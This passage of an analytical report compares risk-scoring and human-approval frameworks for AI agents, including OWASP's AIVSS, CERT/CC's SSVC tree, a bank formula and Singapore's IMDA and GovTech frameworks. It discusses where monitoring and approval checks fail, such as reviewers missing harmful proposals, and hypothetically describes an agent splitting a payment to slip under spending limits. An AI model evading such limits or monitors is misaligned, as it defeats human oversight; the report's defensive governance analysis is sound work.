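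An organisation could also use the four parts of the rubric that vary between actions, which are action authority, reversibility, blast radius and data sensitivity, to score each type of action, and require approval for any type that scores 3 on any of them. In the example, the exchange-rate lookup would go ahead, but the transfer of customer records would need a person's approval.

### A formula for banks

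In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a different way to rate whole agents, based on how banks manage the risks of their statistical models. Each agent gets an impact score, I, from 1 to 10. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, one that makes recommendations to a human with authority over important decisions scores 5, and one that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation scores 10. The head of the business line assigns the score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign it. This makes a senior person outside the business line answerable for the score, which TrustX ARC's rule does not require.

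Autonomy, A, runs from 1 to 5. At 1 a human approves every action, at 3 a human reviews the logs daily, and at 5 nobody reviews individual actions. The third component, T, reflects the agent's tools:

| Class of tool | Points per tool | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only, internal data | 0.5 | Data warehouse queries |
| Read-only, external service | 1.0 | Market data feeds |
| Write access, reversible | 2.5 | Drafts, staging databases |
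| Write access, irreversible | 5.0 | Trades, credit decisions, wire transfers |

T is the sum of the points, up to a maximum of 20. The risk score is

R = α · (I × A) + (1 − α) · T

where α is 0.6, so the maximum is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. A score of at least 28.5 puts an agent in the highest risk tier and a score below 15.2 in the lowest. The credit decision engine in the paper's example has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and 9.5 tool points. It scores 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 9.5 = 33.8, which is in the highest tier.

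Human approval greatly lowers R. If a person approves every action, A is 1 and R cannot exceed 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, so the agent always falls in the lowest tier, even if it makes wire transfers. Adding an approval step may also reduce the impact score, because the benchmark for a 10 includes a lack of human confirmation.

The tier determines how thoroughly the bank tests the agent. Agents in the highest tier undergo simulated attacks and tests of extreme inputs to their tools, while those in the lowest need only a check on the distribution of their outputs. A bank that relies on human approval would therefore test the agent least, even though the formula doesn't measure how many mistakes the approver catches. TrustX ARC has the opposite bias and keeps its decision-support system in the high tier even though a human makes every final decision.

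Narayanan and Nagaraj capped T so that a long list of harmless tools could not inflate the score. They state in the abstract that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but under their formula it can. An agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 scores 12.6 before tools, which is in the lowest tier. Twenty read-only internal tools add 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, raising the score to 16.6, which is in the middle tier. The cap does limit tools to 8 points, too few to lift an agent out of the lowest tier if the rest of its score is small.

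The cap also hides differences at the top of the scale. Four tools for irreversible actions reach the maximum of 20, and so do 40 tools for querying internal data.

### Risk that passes between agents

When agents work together, TrustX ARC gives the whole system the highest tier of any agent in it. Narayanan and Nagaraj instead keep a separate tier for each agent and track failures. They draw the agents as a network in which an arrow runs from each agent to those that use its output. If an agent fails its validation test, the system blocks every agent that depends on its output, directly or through other agents.

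A separate score measures how much the failure affects each blocked agent. It adds 15 points to the agent's own risk score for every failed agent upstream and 5 for every blocked one. The score helps staff decide what to look at first but doesn't affect which agents the system blocks.

Keeping tiers and failures separate means that dozens of harmless agents don't face heavy controls because of one risky agent. But a simple data-retrieval agent may stay in the lowest tier, with the lightest tests, even when it supplies data to an agent that executes trades. To prevent this, the assessor would have to foresee the bad trades and count them in the retrieval agent's impact score.

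The paper tests the method on a simulated bank with 17 agents. When the researchers made the agent that coordinates trades fail, the system blocked the six agents downstream and left the other ten running. The test confirms only that the software follows its blocking rule, which guarantees this result. It doesn't show whether blocking all six would be right in a real bank, where some might work safely without the failed agent's output.

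The framework also monitors agents after launch, which addresses the snapshot problem. It suspends an agent when the provider changes the underlying model, and it compares the agent's written reasoning with reasoning recorded during validation. If the two differ moderately, a human reviewer checks a sample. If they differ greatly, or if nobody resolves a moderate difference in time, the framework takes the agent offline.

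In the simulation, the monitor flagged all seven agents whose reasoning the researchers had altered and none of the ten others. An earlier way of setting the threshold had wrongly flagged about 90% of unaltered agents in the highest tier, so the monitor's accuracy depends heavily on calibration. But the researchers used synthetic vectors to represent reasoning and made the alterations large, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on real agents.

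### What goes wrong when ranks become numbers

The bank formula multiplies and adds scores that are only ranks. Risk analysts have long criticised this practice in risk matrices, tables that turn frequency and severity ratings into a risk level. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

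Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. A matrix from a US military standard puts both in the top frequency category and rates the ten-pound leak higher because each spill is worse. But the one-ounce spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other leak.

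The same reversal can happen with impact and autonomy. Suppose an impact of 10 means a loss 1,000 times as large as an impact of 5, and agents with an autonomy of 5 make uncorrected mistakes ten times as often as agents with an autonomy of 2. An agent with I = 10 and A = 2 then has 100 times the expected loss of an agent with I = 5 and A = 5, but it scores lower before tools are counted (12 versus 15).

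Cox also found that matrices can do worse than random guessing when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are frequent. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains this with a matrix that has two grades on each axis. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 has one high grade, so the matrix rates it medium, although its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.065. A hazard with a frequency of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 has two low grades, so the matrix rates it low, although its risk is higher, at 0.14.

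Companies can expect this pattern with agents, because they have good reason to allow less autonomy where a mistake would do more harm. The problem could not show up in the simulated bank, where the highest-impact agents are also among the most autonomous, so multiplying the two scores ranks them as expected.

How often the problem arises in practice is less clear. Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data in which severity and frequency were negatively correlated (−0.81). The matrix correctly ranked the medium risks above the low ones, although risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. Reversals appeared only after the researchers added hypothetical infections from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

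TrustX ARC avoids the arithmetic, but Cox's other criticisms still apply. The high tier groups very different risks together, and the inputs are subjective. The framework can also rank a greater risk below a smaller one. For example, an agent that scores 2 on all twelve dimensions ranks below an adviser with a single 3 for data sensitivity, even though the agent can modify confidential records across several systems and its changes are only partly reversible.

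Krisper would replace such scales with quantities. A bank would estimate a range for how often an agent fails and how much each failure costs, simulate the possible losses, and compare them with what it can tolerate, such as a 10% chance of losing more than $100,000 in a year. These estimates can validly be added and multiplied. But a bank deploying its first payment agent has few failures to learn from, so its ranges would be wide, and a high tier may express what it knows more honestly.

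## AIVSS: scoring security flaws in agents

The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) scores one security flaw at a time, whereas TrustX ARC rates a whole agent. OWASP develops AIVSS to help security teams decide which flaws to repair first. The score combines a flaw's technical severity with the features of the agent that could make the consequences worse.

### What CVSS measures

The technical part comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Huang, in *CVSS Was Built for Code, Not AI Agents*, calls it the "universal language" of application security. According to *SkillVetBench* (2026), a security test for agent skills, the inputs to version 4.0 cover how hard the flaw is to exploit, how much harm it does to the system that contains it, and how much harm spreads to other systems. An assessor grades each input, and a standard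 function turns the grades into a score.

One of OWASP's worked examples is an agent that keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session. An attacker with an ordinary user account can exploit this over a network and gain complete control of the system, but the damage does not spread to other systems. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.7.

OWASP extends CVSS because the same flaw can do more harm in an agent than in ordinary software. Suppose an attacker can insert commands into a database query. In a passive reporting tool, this exposes the database. An autonomous agent with the same flaw might also interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

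*SkillVetBench* provides some evidence that CVSS misses risks of this kind. Two categories of problem in agent skills, data exposure and supply-chain risk, had CVSS scores of only 1.84 and 2.30, but the test classified them as suspicious because they involved instructions that could make an agent leak data or load harmful software while running. The test uses its own scoring system, so this result shows that the two methods disagree but not how often CVSS is wrong.

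AIVSS accepts only CVSS 4.0 scores, so a company with older scores has to reassess those flaws before it can use AIVSS. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) used CVSS 3.1 because research and vulnerability databases had not fully adopted 4.0.

### Ten factors and two equations

The assessor scores ten features of the agent, called amplification factors, as 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
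|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only on non-critical or test systems | Acts alone on live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful, such as cloud administration |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for searches and answers | Natural-language instructions drive actions |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
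| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Incomplete logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on different roles while running |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Part of a complex group of agents |
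| Self-modification | Fixed | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or write and run code |

The factors count equally, and their sum determines the uplift, which is the amount the agent's features add to the CVSS score:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift closes part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so the total cannot exceed 10. The two multipliers have these values:

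| Multiplier | Situation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers are already exploiting the flaw | 1.00 |
| Threat | A working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists (default) | 0.97 |
| Threat | The flaw is only theoretical | 0.50 |
| Mitigation | Safeguards are absent or ineffective (default) | 1.00 |
| Mitigation | Safeguards are incomplete, unreliable or untested | 0.83 |
| Mitigation | Safeguards are effective, tested and consistently enforceable | 0.67 |

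A demonstrated exploit counts almost as much as a real attack because attacks on agents are often written in plain language, and attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working exploit.

In the retained-credentials example, the factors add up to 8. The uplift is (10 − 8.7) × 0.8 × 0.97 = 1.01, and with no mitigation the AIVSS score is 9.7. AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS: Critical from 9.0, High from 7.0, Medium from 4.0 and Low from 0.1.

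These equations come from version 0.8, which appears to be the latest. Huang (2026) announced it on March 19 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

The version matters because the earlier formula could give very different results. *Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026), an analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, still uses version 0.5, which averages the CVSS score and the factor sum before applying the multipliers. One threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 received an AIVSS score of 6.3, which implies a factor sum of 4. With the same inputs, version 0.8 gives 9.3, which moves the threat from Medium to Critical.

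### What human approval is worth

If the company requires human approval for actions by the agent with the retained credentials, an assessor can record this as lower autonomy, a mitigation, or both.

| How the assessor records approval | Factor sum | Mitigation factor | AIVSS score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 8 | 1.00 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Autonomy 0.5: a person approves critical actions | 7.5 | 1.00 | 9.6 | Critical |
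| Autonomy 0: a person approves every action | 7 | 1.00 | 9.6 | Critical |
| Partial mitigation | 8 | 0.83 | 8.1 | High |
| Strong mitigation | 8 | 0.67 | 6.5 | Medium |
| Autonomy 0 and strong mitigation | 7 | 0.67 | 6.4 | Medium |

Human approval hardly changes an AIVSS score when it is recorded as lower autonomy. It lowers the score by at most 1 point, and it has the least effect on flaws whose CVSS scores are already close to 10. After rounding, the score is the same whether a person approves every action or only the critical ones, so a company can't use it to choose between the two.

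Human approval can determine a flaw's severity band if it is recorded as a mitigation. Strong mitigation reduces even a score of 10 to 6.7, so no flaw with strong mitigation can be rated High or Critical. The bank formula in *Recursive Governance* had a similar weakness, because requiring approval put every agent in the lowest tier.

Under OWASP's definitions, a new approval step that nobody has tested against realistic attacks is a partial mitigation, which gives a score of 8.1. To count as strong, it would have to be effective, tested and consistently enforceable. But the definitions set no minimum detection rate, so one assessor might accept a reviewer who stops 70% of harmful actions while another insists on 99%.

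Approval might also affect the CVSS score, which depends partly on whether an attack needs a user to take part. An assessor who lowers the CVSS score, sets autonomy to 0 and claims strong mitigation would count the same approval button three times. A company that wants comparable scores therefore needs a rule for where to record approval.

### The floor that a safeguard can break

OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor", but strong mitigation lowers the example's AIVSS score to 6.5, below its CVSS score of 8.7. The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, including the CVSS part.

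The minimum mitigation factor of 0.67 reflects a judgement that no safeguard can remove all the extra risk from an agent's features, because agents behave in ways that tests cannot fully anticipate. The project chose the number by consensus and describes it as provisional until organisations report how well their safeguards work.

That reasoning concerns the extra risk, so one alternative is to apply the factor only to the uplift. The example would then score 8.7 + 0.67 × 1.01 = 9.4, and no flaw could score below its CVSS score. But this would give very little credit to a safeguard that stops the attack. A good safeguard can reasonably reduce the risk below the flaw's technical severity, but allowing this means treating the CVSS score as a starting point rather than a floor.

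### Seven critical flaws out of ten

OWASP works through ten examples, all with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

| Flaw | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS | Change of band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | None |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9 | 9.9 | None |
| Supply-chain risk | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | None |
| Access-control violation | 8.7 | 8 | 9.7 | High to Critical |
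| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8 | 9.4 | High to Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | High to Critical |
| Interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | Medium to Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | Medium to High |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | Medium to High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | Low to High |

Some of the increases are easy to defend. In the critical-systems example, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water. CVSS rates the flaw only Medium, partly because the attacker needs a privileged machine on the local network. Few people would want it fixed after an ordinary software bug rated High.

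The CVSS scores spread the ten flaws over all four bands, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. The project warns that its scores are ordinal and tells users not to average them and to treat scores in the same band as equivalent. A team following that advice would treat seven of the ten flaws as equally severe. AIVSS also reverses the order of only one pair, placing cascading failures above identity impersonation, although OWASP states that amplification can significantly reshuffle the list.

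The formula causes this crowding. In an agent with a factor sum of 8, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 gets an AIVSS score of 7.8, which is High. A company whose agents have many of the ten features would see few Medium or Low scores unless it could claim some mitigation.

The score also depends on how the assessor interprets the factors. The rubric describes features of the agent, but the examples often score a factor 0 because it is irrelevant to the flaw. In the goal-manipulation example, an attacker gradually changes what a long-running assistant is trying to do. OWASP scores self-modification as 1 because the agent updates its own goal. In the rubric, a 1 is for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code, so 0.5 seems closer. That change would lower the score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the severity from High to Medium.

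AIVSS counts some facts twice. In the tool-misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development tools raises the CVSS score because the harm can spread to other systems, and it also contributes to the tools and multi-agent factors. Double counting makes little difference to a flaw that already scores 9.4, but it could matter for one in the middle of the scale.

### When the agent is the main problem

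If the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises constraining the agent instead of focusing on the technical flaw. The company could restrict the agent's tools, shorten its memory, reduce its autonomy or increase human oversight.

The goal-manipulation example fits this advice, with a CVSS score of 2.1 and an uplift of 5.0. Limiting the agent's memory to one session and its context to narrow signals would lower the factor sum from 6.5 to 5.5 and the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 6.3. Requiring human approval instead, which sets the autonomy factor to 0, would lower the AIVSS score to 6.7. Either change alone would move the flaw from High to Medium.

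The advice is sensible for attacks on an agent's goals, because they can exploit ordinary language and there may be no line of code to fix. But the formula isn't evidence for the advice. Applied literally, it gives 6.3 even if a repair reduces the CVSS score to 0, although a flaw that can do no harm needs no further attention.

### SSVC, the planned decision tree

OWASP is also working on a companion based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. The assessor answers a few questions, and the answers determine the repair priority.

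The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already uses a tree of this kind, described in its *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. The agency considers whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, its technical impact, whether they can automate the attack, how important the affected system is to the organisation's mission, and the effect on public well-being. The most urgent of the four outcomes, "Act", brings in the organisation's leadership.

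*AIVSS*, from the software vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, includes a draft method for scoring flaws in agents. It considers whether an exploit exists, how much power the agent has, and how much damage a compromise could do. The least powerful agents are copilots, which need human oversight and cannot run code. Specialists have significant autonomy within one domain, and prime movers have broad autonomy and can direct other systems or change their own logic.

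| Agent | Possible damage | No known exploit | Public exploit | Active attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Contained | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot | Significant | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot | Critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Specialist | Contained | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Specialist | Significant | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
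| Specialist | Critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover | Contained | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover | Significant | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover | Critical | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

"Scheduled" means repairing the flaw during regular maintenance, and "out-of-cycle" means doing it sooner. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains that "immediate" may require pausing normal operations, while "defer" means taking no action for now.

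The tree separates cases that AIVSS groups together. Two flaws in powerful agents might both score above 9, but the tree leads to a scheduled repair for one with contained damage and no known exploit, and to immediate action for one that threatens public safety. The tree also includes an explicit question about possible damage, which none of the ten amplification factors explicitly covers.

Human approval has a limited effect here too. Under CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, which explains how to rate an agent's power, an agent whose reasoning nobody can trace is always rated at least a specialist, even if its actions are tightly limited. OWASP describes the agent with the retained credentials as untraceable in this way. If a public exploit existed and the possible damage were significant, the agent's flaw would need an out-of-cycle repair whether approval lowered the agent's rating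 to specialist or left it at prime mover.

CERT/CC recommends rating the agent's power once, and again after major changes, instead of for every flaw. This saves work and stops assessors from scoring the same agent differently each time. The tree is still unfinished. The contributor ahouseholder (2025) opened the proposal, *AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft*, in November 2025 and later labelled it a work in progress, and parts of the explanation are placeholders.

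### Ranking repairs is not reviewing actions

Neither the AIVSS score nor the SSVC tree sets a review threshold for an agent's ordinary actions. A flaw has the same score whether the agent is about to look up a phone number or delete an account. An agent can also make a damaging mistake without any attacker or security flaw, such as deleting the wrong account because it misunderstood its user.

OWASP's procedure for releasing agents comes closest to a review rule. A committee classifies each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk, using AIVSS scores and its own judgement. The class determines how much testing the agent needs, whether to add a human in the loop, and whether senior managers must approve the release. OWASP gives no numerical cut-offs for these classes and no rule for combining the scores of several flaws, although it rules out averaging them. Taking the highest score would put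 many agents in the top class, because single flaws easily reach the upper bands.

AIVSS can still help a company decide what people should review until a flaw is fixed. If the company cannot immediately fix the agent that retains administrator credentials, it could require approval for every action that uses administrator rights and let the agent's other work continue. The score indicates how urgent the repair is, but the company would choose which actions to review based on what the flaw allows an attacker to do.

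## Singapore's framework: approval at chosen checkpoints

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* addresses when an agent should stop and wait for a person, a question that AIVSS leaves open. Under the framework, which has no total score, a company considers a set of risk factors, restricts what the agent can do, and then chooses checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's next action.

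Singapore's government released the voluntary framework in January 2026. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.5 on May 20 and updated it on June 5. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) says controls should match a system's risks and level of autonomy.

### Nine factors and no score

IMDA lists nine factors that affect the impact or likelihood of harm, and gives an example of lower and higher risk for each.

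| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error in the domain | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Executes financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Sees only public information | Needs customers' personal data |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reads data, or has a few set tools | Changes data, or can operate any program on a computer |
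| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the company |
| Access to external systems | Both | Uses an internal knowledge base | Uses the open web or outside services |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Third-party provider | Likelihood | The company built the agent and can inspect it | A vendor reveals little about how the agent works |
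| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent works through a sequence | Several agents decide together |

System complexity covers combinations of other factors. A complex task and a high level of autonomy might each be manageable alone, but together they make an agent harder to predict. A formula that adds up separate ratings does not account for this unless one of the ratings covers such combinations.

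The framework has no numbers or aggregation rule, so low ratings can't offset a severe risk as they can in AURA. But two assessors who agree on all nine factors could disagree about whether to deploy the agent. IMDA asks companies to weigh the risk against the benefits, and points out that ordinary software with fixed rules suits some tasks better than an agent.

### Limits first, approvals second

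Once a company has chosen a task for an agent, the next step is to limit what the agent can do. The company can restrict the agent to the tools and data the task needs, make it follow a set procedure, and run risky work, such as executing code, in an isolated environment. The company also needs a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. If the agent acts for an employee, its permissions should not exceed the employee's own.

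IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. An agent told not to delete records can still delete them by mistake if it has a deletion tool. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, likewise recommends building approval into the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or lose track of a rule in its prompt. Where firm limits are impossible, it recommends more monitoring or human review.

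Good limits also leave people with fewer requests to approve. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which develops Singapore's digital public services, used limits this way when it introduced coding agents. It started with Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had less access to data. The agents also could not use external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.

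In the second phase, GovTech is extending the agents to other government agencies, and then to contractors. It now lets users run agents in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, where they can carry out some commands without constantly asking for permission. This is meant to reduce the mental load on approvers. IMDA's account has no counts of requests or mistakes before and after the change, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

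OCBC, a Singaporean bank, limited its agents much further. Its private banking subsidiary uses them to draft memos on where clients' wealth came from, based on documents such as tax filings and company reports. The agents extract facts, write drafts and check them, but they cannot start work on their own or decide whether to accept a client. People check the analysis of the client's income and financial documents and approve the final memo. The earlier check can stop a wrong income figure from distorting everything that follows.

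Because OCBC's agents only advise, a wrong memo does harm mainly if the reviewer accepts it, so the bank's protection depends heavily on how carefully its reviewers read the memos.

### Four kinds of checkpoint

After setting limits, a company chooses which of the remaining actions need approval. IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data, making a final medical or legal decision, or doing something that could make the company liable.
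- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Actions a user has chosen**, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Feng and colleagues raised the problem that an agent may not recognise a consequential action. The checkpoint for unusual behaviour partly addresses this, because separate monitoring software can compare the delivery route with past routes without relying on the agent's judgement. IMDA also recommends blocking an action by default if no approval policy covers it or nobody is available to approve it.

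The checkpoint for irreversible actions is hard to apply literally, because a person would have to approve every email from a customer-service agent and every $5 purchase. MDDI (2026) stated the principle just as strictly in a written answer to Parliament on May 6, saying that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. Yet one of the framework's autonomy levels describes an agent that needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount. In practice, a company has to decide which irreversible actions are minor enough to go ahead without approval.

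### Choosing the amount

IMDA doesn't say what that amount should be or how to choose it. It notes that some users accept more risk than others, and suggests letting them set their own approval limits in addition to the company's.

In one case study, Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at the base salaries plus a buffer. Secure hardware then blocks any action that exceeds the agent's authority. The director therefore approves the limits for a whole run instead of approving each payment.

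Suppose base salaries total $500,000 and the buffer is 4%, so the ceiling is $520,000. That ceiling would stop a transfer with an extra zero. But if the correct total were $500,000, the agent could overpay one employee by $15,000 without reaching it. Terminal 3 also sets limits on expense claims, which would catch some smaller errors.

Another starting point is the authority a company already gives its staff. In *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, Tan (2026) quotes Menon, the former head of Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), asking why an agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager.

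An employee's spending limit may still be too generous for an agent, because agents work faster. An employee who makes five purchases a day, with a limit of $1,000 each, can spend at most $5,000 a day without approval. An agent that makes 500 purchases a day under the same limit can spend $500,000. It might also split a $3,000 order into three payments that each stay within the limit. A cap on total daily spending would address both problems.

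### Tencent's coding agent

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, sets different default approvals for different types of action in CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its engineers use.

| Action | Approval by default | How long approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files and lists of files | Not required | Not applicable |
| Editing files | Required | One session |
| Running commands on the computer | Required | Permanently, for a project or command |
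| Requesting data over the network | Required | Not specified |
| Using external tools through MCP | Depends on rules that allow, ask or deny | A newly connected server also needs a trust check |

How long an approval lasts matters as much as whether it is given. Permission to run a command can last longer than permission to edit a file, even though a command can delete an entire folder. Permanent approval saves engineers from confirming the same routine command every day, but then nobody reviews later uses of that command.

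Tencent therefore monitors commands for signs of tampering. For example, a developer might permanently allow a command that downloads documentation. If a later command starts the same way but also creates an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again, provided the monitor detects the difference.

Letting the agent read files freely is less risky if it cannot send their contents anywhere. Requiring approval for network requests gives some protection against the leak in the NEXUS example, where an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends it out. A permanently approved command that can transmit data would weaken that protection.

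Tencent also lets users and organisations change the defaults for each project. Automatic file edits may be justified for a prototype with no access to live systems, while a project with access to passwords or production systems needs stricter approval.

For complex commands, CodeBuddy adds an explanation in plain language, for example that a command will copy and compress a database without changing the original. This makes the request much easier to judge, but if the agent has misunderstood its own command, the explanation may contain the same mistake.

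### Monitoring the reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can grow as a system proves reliable, and reviewers also tire of repeated requests. IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs. The reviewer can approve or reject a simple action, but for a plan with many steps, it may be more useful to let them edit it. The company can require a written reason for approving or rejecting a high-risk action.

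Reviewers also need training in how agents commonly fail and enough expertise to judge the work. Someone who builds software by describing it to an agent may not be able to tell whether the code is sound.

A company can then check whether reviewers stay attentive by tracking how often they reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate) and how long they take to decide. IMDA warns that a low override rate may mean reviewers are approving without thinking, and that short response times may indicate automation bias or fatigue.

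A low override rate can also mean that the agent is good, as two invented cases show:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful proposals | 20 | 200 |
| Harmful proposals the reviewer stops | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Detection rate | 100% | 10% |

The two reviewers have the same override rate, but one catches every harmful proposal and the other misses nine in ten. To tell them apart, a company needs to know how many proposals were harmful. It could have a second person re-examine a random sample of approvals, or mix in test requests that a careful reviewer should reject.

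Response times need context too, because two seconds may be enough to approve a familiar file edit but not to read a 300-word plan. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. This can identify a careless reviewer on a careful team, but if most of the team is careless, the careful reviewer would stand out instead.

Companies also need to verify that the checkpoints work. IMDA recommends testing whether an agent requests approval when it should, and attempting forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions hold. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that in October the agency released a starter kit for testing agents. The kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes.

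### GovTech's framework: from capabilities to controls

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents GovTech's more prescriptive method, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework (ARC), which is unrelated to TrustX ARC. The framework starts from an agent's capabilities, meaning the actions it can take on its own, such as running code, searching the internet or making payments.

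Khoo and colleagues chose capabilities over individual tools because many tools do the same thing, while a single tool can allow many different actions. A company using their method goes through five steps:

1. List the agent's capabilities.
2. Look up the associated risks in a register. GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from those that come with a particular capability.
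3. Rate each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood.
4. Keep the risks that reach the company's minimum on both scales.
5. Apply the controls listed for those risks.

The controls have three levels. Companies must adopt Level 0 controls as written and should adopt or adapt Level 1 controls, while Level 2 controls are for high-risk systems. Level 0 includes human confirmation of high-impact or irreversible tool actions. Level 1 includes approval for destructive changes to databases and files, although a permanent deletion seems to fall under both levels.

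The two Singaporean frameworks take the agent's job into account at different stages. IMDA's starts with the job and how much error that job can tolerate. GovTech's starts with what the agent can do, and brings in the job when rating the impact of each risk. For an agent that writes to the public, IMDA's list of irreversible actions suggests that a person should approve a message before the agent sends it. GovTech's controls require approval only for sensitive matters, and restrict the agent to standard processes and prepared templates.

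GovTech's approach gives developers specific safeguards to build, but an assessor who relies on the register may overlook a risk that isn't in it. IMDA's broader factors make it easier to account for unexpected risks but require more judgement. A company could use both, and IMDA refers readers to GovTech's framework for a longer list of controls.

### How much the threshold changes

Khoo and colleagues apply their method to Researcher, a hypothetical agent that searches the web and writes reports. The company sets minimum scores of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. They report that these minimums reduce 38 applicable risks to 10, which require 17 controls. Their detailed assessment in the appendix has only 28 entries, nine of which meet both minimums.

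Applying other minimums to the same 28 entries shows how much depends on the company's choice:

| Minimum impact | Minimum likelihood | Risks that need controls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |

Raising the minimum likelihood from 3 to 4 changes nothing, because no risk with sufficient impact has a likelihood of exactly 3, but raising it from 4 to 5 removes more than half of the risks. A company can't tell how strict a threshold is until it has seen how its own ratings cluster.

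Requiring both minimums can also exclude rare disasters. With Researcher's thresholds, a catastrophic risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would need no specific control, while a risk with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 would. Also keeping every risk with an impact of 5 would fix this.

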